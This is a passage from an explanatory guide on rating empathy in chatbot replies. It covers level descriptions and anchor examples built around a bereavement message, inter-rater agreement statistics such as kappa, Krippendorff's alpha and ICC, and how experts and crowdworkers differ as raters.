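The two clinical scales and the rubric by Chi and colleagues all reserve the top level for responding to feelings the client hasn't put into words. A counsellor in an interview can test a guess about those feelings by seeing how the client reacts, but a rater who has only a two-sentence message and one reply can't tell whether the guess is perceptive or wrong.

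The scales differ on warmth. Moyers and colleagues tell raters not to confuse empathy with sympathy, warmth or support, and Carkhuff put caring in a separate scale for respect, but Shi and colleagues make warmth part of level 4. The reply "You're grieving, and you're angry with yourself for letting it show" is accurate but cool, so it could score very well on the motivational interviewing descriptions and only 3 under the GPT-4o prompt.

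Researchers should also check that their levels cover the replies they expect to rate. Piaget had 32 undergraduates each interview another student, and two experienced raters scored three-minute excerpts. The average score across empathy and four companion scales was 1.51, so the upper levels went almost unused. Chatbots nearly always validate, so they are likely to have the opposite problem. If a scale had two levels below acknowledgement, very few chatbot replies would fall in them.

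The Empathic Communication Coding System, developed for medical consultations, has seven levels. Aster, Ragaller and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT as a Virtual Patient*, used it to rate German medical students who were taking a history from ChatGPT in the role of a patient. The levels are:

- 0: ignoring or denying the patient's perspective
- 1: perfunctory recognition, such as "hmm"
- 2: implicit recognition, which picks up a side issue and not the central one
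- 3: acknowledgement without pursuing the matter
- 4: acknowledgement and pursuit
- 5: confirmation of the patient's perspective
- 6: sharing a feeling or experience of one's own

Raters apply these levels only where the patient has provided an opening by describing an emotion, a hardship or some progress. Students therefore don't lose marks for showing no empathy when a patient gives routine information, such as a date of birth. The raters found 93 openings in 28 chats and scored the students' responses at level 0 for 34 and level 2 for 41. The two raters' intraclass correlation was 0.77, so roughly three quarters of the variation in scores came from real differences between responses.

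### Sorting the examples back

An example reply helps only if other people see in it what its author meant it to show. Psychologists who study job performance have a procedure for checking this, which Smith and Kendall introduced in 1963. It produces a behaviourally anchored rating scale, on which a specific behaviour illustrates each point.

First, people who know the job describe real instances of good, middling and poor work and group them by the quality each illustrates, such as punctuality or tact. A second group receives the instances in random order, without the grouping, and assigns each to a quality. This step is called retranslation, because it resembles checking a translation by having someone else translate it back. The designers discard any instance that the second group scatters across several qualities. Judges then rate how good or bad each remaining instance is, and the designers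 keep those whose ratings are close together.

An empathy scale that measures only one quality can use a simpler version, in which the second group sorts example replies into levels. Suppose ten people get the five descriptions and thirty shuffled replies. A reply meant for level 4 can stay if nine of them put it there. If five put it at 3, four at 4 and one at 5, it has to be dropped, because it would also confuse raters who consulted it. If several replies meant for level 4 end up at 3, the problem is probably the description. The people who wrote the replies shouldn't sort them, since they already know the intended levels.

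The evidence that all this produces better ratings is weak. In *Behavior-Based Versus Trait-Oriented Performance Ratings* (1975), 23 US Navy officers rated their subordinates in three formats. The behaviourally anchored scales did somewhat better than the two formats without anchors on three of four measures. In *An empirical comparison of the relative effects of rater response biases* (1974), 30 graduate students rated three professors whom they had all studied under. In every format, the students were too lenient and let their general impression of a professor influence the separate ratings. Other comparisons have found no advantage for anchored scales. These studies are small and old, and they concern colleagues and teachers whom the raters had known for months. A rater of chatbot replies has the whole text on screen, so the results, favourable or not, may not apply.

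Examples can also bias ratings. In *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating*, 180 people watched videotaped lectures and rated them on scales that contained examples of good or bad teaching. The examples came from the tapes but weren't typical of the lecturer. Ratings shifted towards the examples whether people read the scale before or after watching, which suggests that the examples distorted what people remembered rather than what they noticed while watching.

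Raters can reread a text reply, so they depend less on memory and the effect may be smaller. But chatbots often repeat themselves, so an example is likely to share a sentence with the replies under review. If the level 2 example opens with "I'm so sorry for your loss", raters may give a 2 to every reply that opens that way, however good the rest is. A simple precaution is to use the same opening in examples at two levels.

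A short sorting exercise is probably still worthwhile for most teams. It takes an afternoon and exposes unclear level descriptions before raters use them on a thousand replies.

### A scale for the bereavement message

The scale below is an untested illustration. It measures how far a reply acknowledges and validates what the person feels. Raters would record advice, offers of help and dismissive remarks separately. All the example replies answer the message "My mother died three weeks ago and I keep crying at work. I feel pathetic."

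| Level | Description | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not respond to the person's feelings, or dismisses them | "You could ask your manager about bereavement leave. Employers set different rules, so read your contract first and check whether you have to take all the days together." |
| 2 | Responds to the distress with sympathy that would suit almost anyone in this situation | "I'm so sorry for your loss. This must be a very difficult time, and my thoughts are with you all. You could ask your manager about bereavement leave." |
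| 3 | Acknowledges a feeling or reaction that this person described | "It sounds as though you're grieving for your mother, and also feeling ashamed because the tears keep coming at work. You could ask your manager about bereavement leave." |
| 4 | Also treats the feeling or reaction as understandable | "Three weeks is very recent, so of course you're still crying, and it's understandable that crying at work feels humiliating. You could ask your manager about bereavement leave." |
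| 5 | Also identifies something behind the feeling that the person hasn't said, with support from the message | "Of course you're crying so soon after losing her. Perhaps you feel pathetic because you expected to be coping by now. You could ask your manager about bereavement leave." |

Each reply has 28 or 29 words and includes the same suggestion about leave, so raters can't infer from the examples that longer replies should score higher or that advice should lower the score.

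A rater can separate level 1 from level 2 by deleting the practical advice and checking whether anything left responds to the distress. In the level 1 reply, nothing does. To separate level 2 from level 3, the rater can check whether the sentence responding to the distress would have to change if the person felt something else. "This must be a very difficult time" would suit a mourner who felt numb, relieved or furious, but the level 3 reply fits only someone who is ashamed of crying.

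The level 3 reply describes the shame and the tears without comment, and the level 4 reply adds that they make sense. It doesn't endorse the idea that the person is pathetic, because that would be cruel.

The top level is the riskiest. The person doesn't say they expected to cope, but "three weeks", "keep crying" and "pathetic" together suggest it, and the reply offers the idea with a "perhaps". Nothing in the message supports a guess that the person feels guilty about not visiting more often, so that guess would add nothing to the score, however insightful it sounded.

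### Hard cases

Raters could easily disagree about a reply that is generous but practical:

> "I can draft an email asking your manager for two weeks off, list the paperwork you still have to deal with, and stay and talk for as long as you need tonight."

One careful rater gives the reply a 1 because it never mentions a feeling, while another gives it a 3, reasoning that nobody would offer all this without understanding how badly the person is coping. If the scale starts with a gate question, "Does the reply refer to what the person feels?", both raters must answer no and give a 1. Chi and colleagues reinforce this by requiring explicit evidence in the text, so raters may not infer what the writer understood.

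The results still list the offer under its own heading when the reply scores a 1. That score may seem harsh, since the reply could be the most useful message the person receives that day.

The second case is a long reply of stock sympathy:

> "I'm so deeply sorry for your loss. Losing a loved one is one of the hardest things anyone can go through, and no words can take away the pain. Please know that you are never alone. Grief is a journey, and everyone travels it at their own pace. Be gentle with yourself, take all the time you need, and remember that brighter days will come. I'm always here for you, and I'm sending you strength and comfort at this difficult time."

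A rater could defend a 4 by pointing out that "one of the hardest things anyone can go through" gives a reason for the grief, and that "at their own pace" allows for the tears. A second rater gives the reply a 2 because it could be sent to any grieving person. The gate can't settle this, since "the pain" refers to a feeling, but a tie-break rule can. Raters score the single best sentence, which earns a 3 or more only if it responds to something this person said they feel or do. None of the six sentences mentions crying, work or shame, so the reply gets a 2.

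The first half of that rule comes from Chi and colleagues. It lets length affect the score again, because a longer reply has more chances to include a good sentence. Under this rule, a reply such as "Of course you're crying. But it's been three weeks, and you need to pull yourself together" also scores too high, because the first sentence earns a 4 whatever comes after it. Moyers and colleagues instead have raters judge a whole segment at once. The raters may use 3 for mixed practice, and generally don't give a 5 if the segment contains a prominent example of poor practice. For single replies, the best-sentence rule is easier to apply consistently, but it needs an exception that caps the score at 2 when the reply also dismisses the feeling.

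The third reply has only 11 words:

> "Three weeks. Of course you're crying. Nothing about that is pathetic."

Many people would be glad to get this reply. One rater gives it a 4 because it treats the crying as natural and gives the reason in two words. Another gives it a 2 because it never names grief or shame, and its last sentence seems to the rater to contradict what the person said they feel. They disagree because the description of level 4 doesn't specify whether a reply has to name the emotion, or whether "I feel pathetic" is a feeling to accept or a judgement to dispute, not because either rater is careless.

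The designer's best remedy here is to add this reply to the guide as a second example of level 4, with a note that crying counts as a reaction the person described and that disputing a harsh self-judgement isn't the same as dismissing a feeling. Chi and colleagues likewise score contradicting a person's self-blame separately from validation. The new example also shows raters that a very short reply can score well.

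The reply still doesn't get a 5, because it identifies nothing that the person left unsaid. The illustration takes this limitation from the clinical scales, where greater depth always means a higher level. Three weeks after a death, a person may not want a stranger or a chatbot to interpret their feelings. A team that finds this persuasive could define level 5 by how closely the reply fits the message, but raters will disagree more about fit than about whether a reply goes beyond the message.

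### Flaws that examples bring in

Chi and colleagues' example replies for emotional validation are 11, 8, 11 and 36 words long at levels 1 to 4. Their instructions include "Length is not a score", but the only example at the top level is more than three times as long as any other. A rater who isn't sure what "deeply attuned" means may well judge by length.

Shi and colleagues took more care over this when they wrote pairs of replies for testing automatic evaluators. They balanced the lengths within each pair and toned down formulaic apologies and reassurance. In one published pair, the user has packed every fork in the house and can't eat a takeaway. The warmer reply has 49 words and the colder one 68, and both suggest chopsticks, a neighbour or a shop. Anchor writers can use the same method, or supply a short and a long example for each level.

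A level can also be flawed because it combines replies that have little in common. On the validation scale by Chi and colleagues, level 1 covers both faint sympathy and outright invalidation. A reply that ignores the person's feelings fails the gate and gets 0, while "You're probably overreacting a bit" passes it and gets 1, so a chatbot that belittles its users would outscore one that only gives advice.

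Some of their other scales have a related problem. Level 1 for esteem support, which means affirming the person's worth, is headed "No Warmth / Absent" and has the example "Here are three steps you can take to resolve this." That reply doesn't mention the person's worth, so a rater would already have answered no at the gate, and in practice scores jump from 0 to 2.

Described levels are just as prone to this. Level 4 in the GPT-4o prompt requires a reply to be warm, validating and responsive. "Crying is a normal reaction three weeks after a death, and so is embarrassment about it" is validating but not warm, and "Sending you the biggest hug, you lovely person" is warm but not validating, so neither has an obvious place on the scale. Designers can find these gaps by looking at every "and" in a description and trying to write a reply that meets only one of the requirements it joins. If they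 succeed, they have to decide which requirement determines the level.

The last flaw appears when a team uses its anchors on a different kind of distress. Chi and colleagues wrote validation examples that seem to be about someone hurt by another person, and the top one mentions betrayal and lost trust. A rater who applies it to a bereavement has no betrayal to look for. The bereavement examples would work no better for someone who is furious with a partner. "Of course you're crying" doesn't fit, and changing it to "of course you're furious" can mean taking sides, which is hardly a risk with grief.

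Scales designed for spoken conversation cause similar problems when applied to written chatbot replies. Level 1 of the Empathic Communication Coding System is a murmur such as "hmm", which Aster and colleagues note that written chat can't properly represent. Level 6 would require a chatbot to make up a feeling or experience. In *Measuring perceived empathy in dialogue systems*, Concannon and Tomalin (2023) dealt with the change of medium by removing the items on gestures and other non-verbal cues from a scale designed for therapists. The motivational interviewing scale would need larger changes. A single chatbot reply could hardly qualify for level 5, because the examples for that level include "many accurate complex reflections" and raters normally judge a 20-minute segment.

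The level descriptions can usually stay the same from one kind of distress to another, but the example replies need to be replaced and the new ones sorted again. For some messages, raters also need a separate question about safety. If the person had written "I can't see the point of going on without her", a reply could show a perfect understanding of their despair and earn a 5 without asking whether they were safe. A high empathy score should never offset a failure on the safety question.

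## Calculating how far raters agree

Even when a scale has clear levels and good examples, two people who score the same replies will disagree about some of them. Several statistics measure how far raters agree, and the same ratings can show very high agreement on one and almost none on another.

Suppose two raters independently score ten replies that range from curt to very warm. Call these ratings set A:

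| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Rater 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

### Counting matches

Exact agreement is the share of replies that get the same score from both raters. In set A, it is six out of ten, or 60%. Agreement within one point also counts replies whose scores differ by one point. In set A, it is 100%, because the raters never differ by more than that.

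Exact agreement and agreement within one point are easy to understand, but both count agreement that happens by chance. Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, describes two raters who each label 10% of people "depressed" at random. They would agree 82% of the time, mostly because both usually choose "not depressed". Agreement within one point is a very lenient measure on a five-point scale. Raters who chose among all five scores at random, with equal probability, would be within one point of each other 52% of the time, and raters who used only 4 and 5 would always be.

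### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa compares exact agreement with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each score. In set A, rater 1 gives each of the five scores to a fifth of the replies, so a randomly chosen score from rater 1 has a one-in-five chance of matching any score rater 2 gives. Kappa is (0.60 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 0.50, so the raters achieved half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

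This unweighted kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5, which makes little sense for an ordered scale. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements a larger penalty. The quadratic version squares each difference, so a gap of one point counts as 1, a gap of two as 4 and a gap of four as 16:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed mean squared difference ÷ expected mean squared difference)

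In set A, the raters differ by one point on four of the ten replies, so the observed mean squared difference is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. The expected mean is the average squared difference when each of rater 1's ten scores is paired with each of rater 2's, regardless of which replies they belong to. Across those 100 pairs, it is 3.6. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.4 ÷ 3.6 = 0.89.

Linear weights, which count a two-point gap as 2 rather than 4, give 0.74. The same twenty scores can therefore give kappas of 0.50, 0.74 or 0.89. De Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales* that the choice of weights is partly arbitrary. Kappas with different weights generally aren't comparable.

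Quadratic weights also have the odd property that, in some cases, agreement on the middle score has no effect on kappa. *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa* (2012) therefore recommends linear weights for anyone reporting a single figure. Set A is one such case. If both raters gave a 3 to ten more replies, exact agreement would rise from 60% to 80% and linear kappa would rise to 0.78, but quadratic kappa would stay at 0.89. Because quadratic weights are common, dropping them would make results harder to compare with earlier work, so a team might as well report both kappas.

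Krippendorff's alpha is also 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It calculates expected disagreement from all the raters' scores pooled together, so it works with any number of raters, even if some don't score every reply. When disagreement is measured by squared differences between scores, alpha for set A is 0.89.

Alpha also requires a decision about how to count disagreements. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, four readers sorted breast cancer samples into five ordered groups. Alpha was 0.83 when the calculation took the order into account and 0.56 when it treated the groups as unrelated categories.

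### When every reply is warm

Now suppose the two raters score ten replies from a recent chatbot, all of them warm. Call these ratings set B:

| Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Number of replies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 |

As before, exact agreement is 60%, all pairs of ratings are within one point, and the observed mean squared difference is 0.4, but weighted kappa falls from 0.89 to 0.05.

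Each rater gives seven 5s and three 4s. If they assigned those scores at random, they would disagree on 42% of replies, always by one point. The expected mean squared difference is therefore now 0.42, and kappa is 1 − 0.4 ÷ 0.42 = 0.05. The raters agreed on 60% of replies, compared with the 58% expected by chance.

Statisticians call this problem restricted range. Hallgren gives the example of raters who use the same five-point scale to score therapists' empathy in two clinics. Reliability is good in the first clinic, where scores spread across all five points, but low in the second, where the therapists are highly trained and get mostly 4s and 5s. The raters may be making errors of the same size in both clinics.

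A kappa of 0.05 shows that the two raters don't distinguish a 4 from a 5 in the same way. Rater 2 gave a 5 to 71% of the replies that rater 1 scored 5, and to 67% of those that rater 1 scored 4. This doesn't show that the raters were careless, or that they would disagree about a cold reply. The team can report that both raters found all ten replies warm, but it has almost no basis for treating the 5s as better than the 4s. Averages over hundreds of replies could still reveal a difference between two chatbots, because random errors partly cancel out. But a developer who trained a model on individual scores like these would mostly be rewarding noise.

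Recent chatbots nearly always acknowledge and validate, so their scores are likely to look more like set B than set A. Researchers can easily miss this if they calculate a single coefficient for these and weaker replies together. Pooling sets A and B gives a high weighted kappa of 0.88, although the raters could barely tell the chatbot's replies apart. A study that compares chatbots with human writers should therefore also report agreement on the chatbot replies alone.

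Agreement can also depend on how researchers choose the replies. Chi and colleagues tested their expert raters on replies picked for their low and high endorsement scores. This is a sensible way to find out whether raters can recognise endorsement at all, but agreement could be lower on a random sample of replies in which endorsement varied less.

Researchers disagree about what to report when nearly all the scores are the same. In *Automatic Bone Removal in CBCT Scans of the Body Trunk*, a medical imaging study, almost every rating was a 1. The paper uses percentage agreement as its main measure because, when ratings vary so little, a few mismatches can bring alpha down to about 0. But Hallgren regards percentage agreement as a discredited measure of reliability.

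Reporting both figures seems best, because percentage agreement shows how often two raters give the same score, and kappa shows whether their scores distinguish one reply from another.

A team that wants to separate very good replies from good ones has to change the scale or the replies. Hallgren suggests widening the scale to nine points, adjusting the anchors or dropping the scale, preferably after a pilot. For chatbot replies, new anchors are probably the best option, because a nine-point scale without new descriptions would mostly give raters more ways to disagree.

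A restricted range also makes kappa unstable in small samples. If rater 2 changed one 4 to a 5 to match rater 1, kappa would rise from 0.05 to 0.21 in set B, but only from 0.89 to 0.92 in set A.

### A rater who is always one point higher

Raters can also disagree by a constant amount. In set C, rater 1 gives eight replies scores of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, and rater 2 scores each reply one point higher. The correlation between their scores is a perfect 1, although they never give the same reply the same score.

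Weighted kappa falls between these extremes. Every squared difference is 1, so the observed mean squared difference is also 1. The mean expected by chance is 3.5, which gives a kappa of 1 − 1 ÷ 3.5 = 0.71. That 3.5 is the sum of the two raters' variances (1.25 each) and the squared gap between their average scores (1).

The raters in set C have perfect consistency but not perfect absolute agreement. Koo and Li (2016) explain the difference with two equations in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*. Consistency is how closely one rater's score *y* follows *y* = *x* + *c*, where *x* is the other rater's score and *c* is a constant, while absolute agreement is how closely it follows *y* = *x*.

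The two raters in set C ranked the replies in the same order, but with a pass mark of 4, rater 1 would pass two replies and rater 2 would pass four.

A fair comparison between chatbots depends on who rates which replies. If both raters score every reply from two chatbots, rater 2's generosity raises both averages equally. If rater 1 scores all of one chatbot's replies and rater 2 scores all of the other's, that generosity raises only the second chatbot's average, by a full point.

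Large online studies usually fall in between, because each participant sees only a few of the replies. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark write in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* that differences in leniency then affect even the ranking of the replies. The less the groups of raters overlap from one reply to the next, the more those differences count as error. If each rater scores only one reply, researchers can't separate leniency from other kinds of error.

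### One rater or the average of several

To calculate the intraclass correlation, or ICC, researchers divide the variation in scores into parts. One part comes from real differences between the replies, and another comes from some raters being more generous than others. The rest, called the residual, includes random error and individual raters' reactions to particular replies. The two main forms differ in whether generosity counts as error:

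consistency ICC = reply variance ÷ (reply variance + residual variance)

absolute-agreement ICC = reply variance ÷ (reply variance + rater variance + residual variance)

For the three sets, the statistics are:

| Statistic | Set A (mixed replies) | Set B (all warm) | Set C (one rater always higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Agreement within one point | 100% | 100% | 100% |
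| Unweighted kappa | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared differences) | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Consistency ICC, single rater | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC, single rater | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.74 |

A negative kappa, as in set C, means that the raters matched less often than chance would predict. Hallgren treats quadratic weighted kappa and the single-rater consistency ICC as identical, but by de Raadt and colleagues' formulas they are equal only when the raters have the same average score. In set C, where the averages differ by a point, the weighted kappa is 0.71 and the ICC is 1.00.

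The ICCs in the table describe the scores of a single rater. If a study averages the scores of several raters for each reply, it needs an average-rater ICC. Raters' individual errors partly cancel out in an average, so the error variance is divided by the number of raters, *k*. This leads to the Spearman–Brown formula:

average-rater ICC = *k* × single-rater ICC ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × single-rater ICC)

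When Chi and colleagues asked untrained people to score replies, the single-rater ICC was 0.29 for how soothing a reply was and 0.08 for endorsement. With three raters, 0.29 becomes (3 × 0.29) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.29) = 0.55. More raters would raise the figures like this:

| Raters averaged | Starting from 0.29 | Starting from 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
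| 46 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Ten raters per reply is affordable for many studies, but 46 rarely is. Both numbers are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the estimate of 0.29 runs from 0.15 to 0.44, so reaching 0.80 could take from 6 to 23 raters. The interval for the estimate of 0.08 includes zero, and if the true value is zero, no number of raters would be enough.

A study should report the form of the ICC that matches how it uses the scores. Often, two people rate a sample of replies to check reliability, and then one person rates the rest. The single-rater ICC is the right one in that case, even though two people did the check. If the study uses averaged ratings, both the average and single-rater ICCs are worth reporting, because a reader who sees only an average ICC of 0.80 could assume that any two raters would largely agree, when the single-rater ICC might be 0.29.

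Comparing a new rater with the average of experts' scores can also make the rater look better than the experts when they are equally good. Suppose two experts' scores correlate at 0.40, and a third rater's scores correlate with each expert's at 0.40 too. The third rater's correlation with the experts' average is 0.48, because averaging removes some of the noise in the experts' scores. Chi and colleagues give a similar warning about comparing language models with averaged expert scores.

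Averaging does not remove errors that raters share. If a long reply deserves a 2 under the rubric but people tend to give it a 3, the average of a hundred ratings will be very close to 3. The ICC won't reveal the problem, because raters who all gave one point for every ten words would agree closely while scoring only length. Kumar and colleagues' crowdworkers tended to score higher than experts, and averaging did not close the gap, perhaps partly because the crowdworkers shared errors. To find a shared bias, researchers need an outside comparison, such as expert scores or pairs of replies that differ only in length.

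### Verbal grades and what to report

Papers often translate a coefficient into a word such as "substantial". The words come from several competing schemes, which can grade the same number very differently:

| Scheme | Used for | Grade for 0.62 | Grade for 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Kappa | Substantial | Substantial |
| Fleiss | Kappa | Fair to good | Excellent |
| Krippendorff | Kappa and alpha | Too low to rely on | Tentative conclusions only |
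| Cicchetti | ICC | Good | Excellent |
| Koo and Li | ICC | Moderate | Good |

None of these cut-offs follows from the mathematics. *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging* notes that Landis and Koch called their own cut-offs arbitrary, yet most of the imaging studies in that review used them to interpret kappa. The grades also don't account for the range of the replies. On Landis and Koch's scale, agreement would be "almost perfect" for Set A and "slight" for Set B, although the raters made four one-point errors in each.

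A better benchmark is how well competent people agree on the same task. For this reason, Kumar and colleagues compared other raters with the agreement among their experts. But if the experts agree poorly with each other, the benchmark is easy to meet.

Readers need to know exactly which coefficient a study used to interpret its value. *On the usefulness of interrater reliability coefficients* applied 20 coefficients to the same four data sets and got very different values. Researchers who report kappa have to state the weights, and those who report alpha have to state how they measured the distance between scores. For an ICC, they have to state whether it describes consistency or absolute agreement, whether it applies to one rater or the average of several, and whether the same raters scored every reply.

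In *Benchmarking Generative AI Chatbots in Preventive Medicine*, a study of chatbots' accuracy and completeness, Alshahrani, Alsabaani and colleagues (2026) specify quadratic weights for kappa and absolute agreement for the ICC. They explain that they needed raters to give the same scores, not just rank the answers in the same order. They also warn that good answers can bunch at the top of a three-point scale.

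The reader also needs the number of raters and replies, a confidence interval, and a count of how often each rater used each score. Studies often leave out the interval. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) mentions this among the common faults that a review found in studies of fetal heart monitoring. The counts make restricted range and leniency easy to see. For two raters, a five-by-five table of their paired scores is even better, because readers can calculate every kappa in this section from it. For ICCs, ten Hove and colleagues ask researchers to publish the separate variances so that others can calculate the form they need.

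Finally, a study should say whether the raters worked independently. Raters often discuss their differences and agree on a final score, which can improve the scores. But a coefficient calculated from the final scores doesn't show how far two people would agree on their own, so researchers have to calculate it from the scores the raters gave before they talked.

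## Choosing and training human raters

How far raters agree depends partly on who they are. Studies of empathy in text have relied on three groups: experts, who study, teach or practise supportive communication; crowdworkers, who are members of the public doing short paid tasks online, usually with little training; and recipients, the distressed people who received the replies.

Experts can tell a paraphrase from a stock phrase and will usually read a long rubric. Crowdworkers probably react more like the people who use chatbots than experts do. Only recipients know whether a reply made them feel understood, but they may not be able to say which sentence did it.

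### Experts and crowdworkers on the same conversations

Kumar and colleagues compared experts with crowdworkers on 200 conversations, 50 from each of four datasets. Three of the datasets accompany EPITOME, Lend an Ear and Perceived Empathy. The fourth, Empathetic Dialogues, contains chats in which one crowdworker describes an emotional experience and another responds. People wrote the supportive replies in all four datasets' conversations.

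The four frameworks have 21 questions in total, and the raters answered each framework's questions for a separate set of 50 conversations. Three experts gave 1,050 ratings each, and Kumar and colleagues compared these 3,150 ratings with 2,844 by crowdworkers. The experts, all among the paper's authors, were two senior communication professors and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. They worked independently, using the same questions as the crowdworkers and a brief overview of the frameworks.

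Across the 21 questions, the median weighted kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. The preprint's discussion gives the second median as 0.20, but the 21 figures in its results have a median of 0.33.

One question from Empathetic Dialogues closely resembles the usual single rating. It asks, on a five-point scale, whether the responses showed an understanding of the person's feelings. Pairs of experts had kappas of 0.51 to 0.62 on this question, while the experts and the crowd had 0.15. This is how it compares with some of the more specific questions:

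| What the question asks about | Framework | Pairs of experts | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that explore feelings | EPITOME | 0.74–0.84 | 0.51 |
| Practical support, including advice | Perceived Empathy | 0.69–0.81 | 0.34 |
| Encouraging the person to say more | Lend an Ear | 0.62–0.73 | 0.43 |
| Unsolicited advice | Lend an Ear | 0.54–0.70 | 0.33 |
| Making the person feel validated | Perceived Empathy | 0.59–0.69 | 0.19 |
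| Understanding of feelings (single rating) | Empathetic Dialogues | 0.51–0.62 | 0.15 |
| Warmth, compassion or concern | EPITOME | 0.35–0.56 | 0.70 |
| Dismissing emotions | Lend an Ear | 0.35–0.51 | 0.12 |
| Validating emotions | Lend an Ear | 0.25–0.58 | 0.32 |
| Communicating understanding | EPITOME | 0.26–0.62 | 0.37 |
| Paraphrasing to show understanding | Lend an Ear | 0.37–0.47 | 0.14 |

The experts agreed most about questions and advice, which are easy to spot. They agreed much less about whether a supporter had shown understanding. For example, "I know how hard that is" could be a sign of understanding or just politeness.

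The experts also agreed more on whether a reply would make someone feel validated than on whether a supporter had validated emotions, although the two questions sound similar. The first question comes from Perceived Empathy, whose questions overlap so much that the experts may have been agreeing on a general impression. The second is about much longer conversations, typically 13 turns, in which a supporter can validate one feeling and dismiss the next.

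### How crowdworkers differ

The crowdworkers were more generous than the experts, giving higher average scores on 18 of the 21 questions. On EPITOME, they found a strong expression of understanding in 50% of the conversations, compared with 20% for the experts. When a supporter asked a lonely person, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?", the crowdworker gave the question the top score, while the experts all called it a weak exploration because it left the support to somebody else.

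Crowdworkers sometimes reached the opposite judgement from experts, not just a more generous one. In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations whose median expert rating was dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the supporter had validated the person's emotions or shown understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers give supporters credit for meaning well, while experts stick to the definitions, but they acknowledge that the two groups may also have put in different amounts of effort.

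They conclude that training crowdworkers does not close the gap with experts. The crowdworkers who rated the EPITOME conversations had up to an hour of training, with feedback on 100 practice ratings, but their kappa with the experts on exploratory questions was only 0.51, compared with at least 0.74 between pairs of experts.

But the same figures give some reason to think training helps. The trained crowdworkers' three kappas with the experts were 0.70, 0.51 and 0.37, while only one of the other crowdworkers' 18 kappas was above 0.43. On warmth and concern, the trained crowdworkers agreed with the experts' median rating better than the experts agreed with each other, partly because agreement with a pooled score is usually higher than agreement with a single rater. EPITOME also has a shorter scale and different replies, so an hour of training can't explain the whole difference between the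 trained crowdworkers and the others, but it may still be worth paying for.

### Would more training make experts agree?

Kumar and colleagues call their figures for agreement between experts a conservative lower bound. Communication researchers normally write a detailed coding guide and train raters repeatedly until they reach a minimum level of agreement, and these experts had done neither. Trained raters using another framework for comforting messages have reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73.

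Trained raters don't need to be senior. For *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), psychology students learned a coding scheme and rated 50 utterances on each of four aspects of empathy. The ICC between raters was at least 0.60 for every aspect. It was lowest for emotional reactions and reflection, which require more inference than spotting a question.

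A study of chatbot replies gives reason to doubt the lower bound. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The replies responded to invented messages about mental health problems, including suicidal thoughts and psychosis. The psychiatrists used five-point scales with a description for every level. They first spent 90 minutes going through the scales, rating practice replies and discussing their differences.

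For empathy and validation, the ICC for a single psychiatrist was 0.20. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised it only to 0.44, and Krippendorff's alpha was −0.02, about the level expected by chance. One psychiatrist's empathy scores averaged 1.24 points higher than another's.

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. One first checked whether a reply could hurt someone, and accepted a safe reply even if it did little else. Another counted a safe but cold reply as a failure, because the person might close the chat and not try again. The third wanted replies to take account of the user's culture. These priorities probably influenced what each psychiatrist counted as empathy. One psychiatrist's empathy scores had a correlation of 0.90 with scores for how clearly the chatbot stated its limits, while for another the correlation was 0.05.

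Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle and that better measurement would not resolve the disagreement. The interviews support this, but two features of the study could also have lowered agreement. The empathy scale combined warmth, compassion and absence of stigma, so raters could differ about which mattered most, and the replies may have been much alike. Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, guaranteed a mixture of good and bad replies in three of their datasets by picking conversations from the top, middle and bottom of the earlier crowd scores.

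Similar replies can't explain a gap of 1.24 points in average scores, though, so the psychiatrists must also have used different standards. Longer training might have brought their standards closer. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) report in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* that formal training for the motivational interviewing scale has taken 39 to 40 hours, and even then agreement on some of its dimensions was only fair.

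A team that rates chatbots therefore shouldn't assume that its experts will reach 0.58. It can measure their agreement with little effort by having them all score the same 50 or so replies before the main study.

### Reading the high ICCs

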